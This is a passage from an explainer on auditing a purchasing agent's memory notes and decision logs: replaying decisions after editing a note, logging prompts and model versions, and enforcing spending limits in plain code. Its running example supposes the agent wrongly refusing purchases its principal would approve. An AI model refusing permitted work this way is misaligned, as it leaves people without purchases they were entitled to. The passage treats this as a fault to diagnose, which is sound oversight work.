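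Suppose the office discovers that its agent has been refusing purchases that Maria would have approved. Someone can search the log for every decision in which the agent retrieved note 12, change the note to "Ask Maria before buying anything over £200", and replay those decisions. If the agent now asks, the office has fixed the problem and learned something about its cause. If the agent still refuses, the wording of note 12 wasn't the whole problem, and the office can try changing another note. In a trained network without such a store, nobody can look up every decision that used a particular fact, and the office would have to start its search for a cause with hundreds of thousands of neurons instead of three notes.

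The builder can also make these tests more informative. If each note contains a single fact, deleting it removes only one concept, which brings the store closer to a localist code. Keeping the raw record next to each lesson also helps, since agents seem to depend on raw records more than on lessons. The log should include the exact prompt, the model version and its settings, because an observer can't rerun a decision without them. Even with this information, she can't rerun it if the provider has withdrawn the model.

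The builder can enforce important rules in ordinary code instead of leaving them to the model. A few lines could hold any order over £200 until Maria approves it, and the log would then show for certain that this rule had held the chair order. Whether Norwood's late delivery justifies buying elsewhere would still be up to the model.
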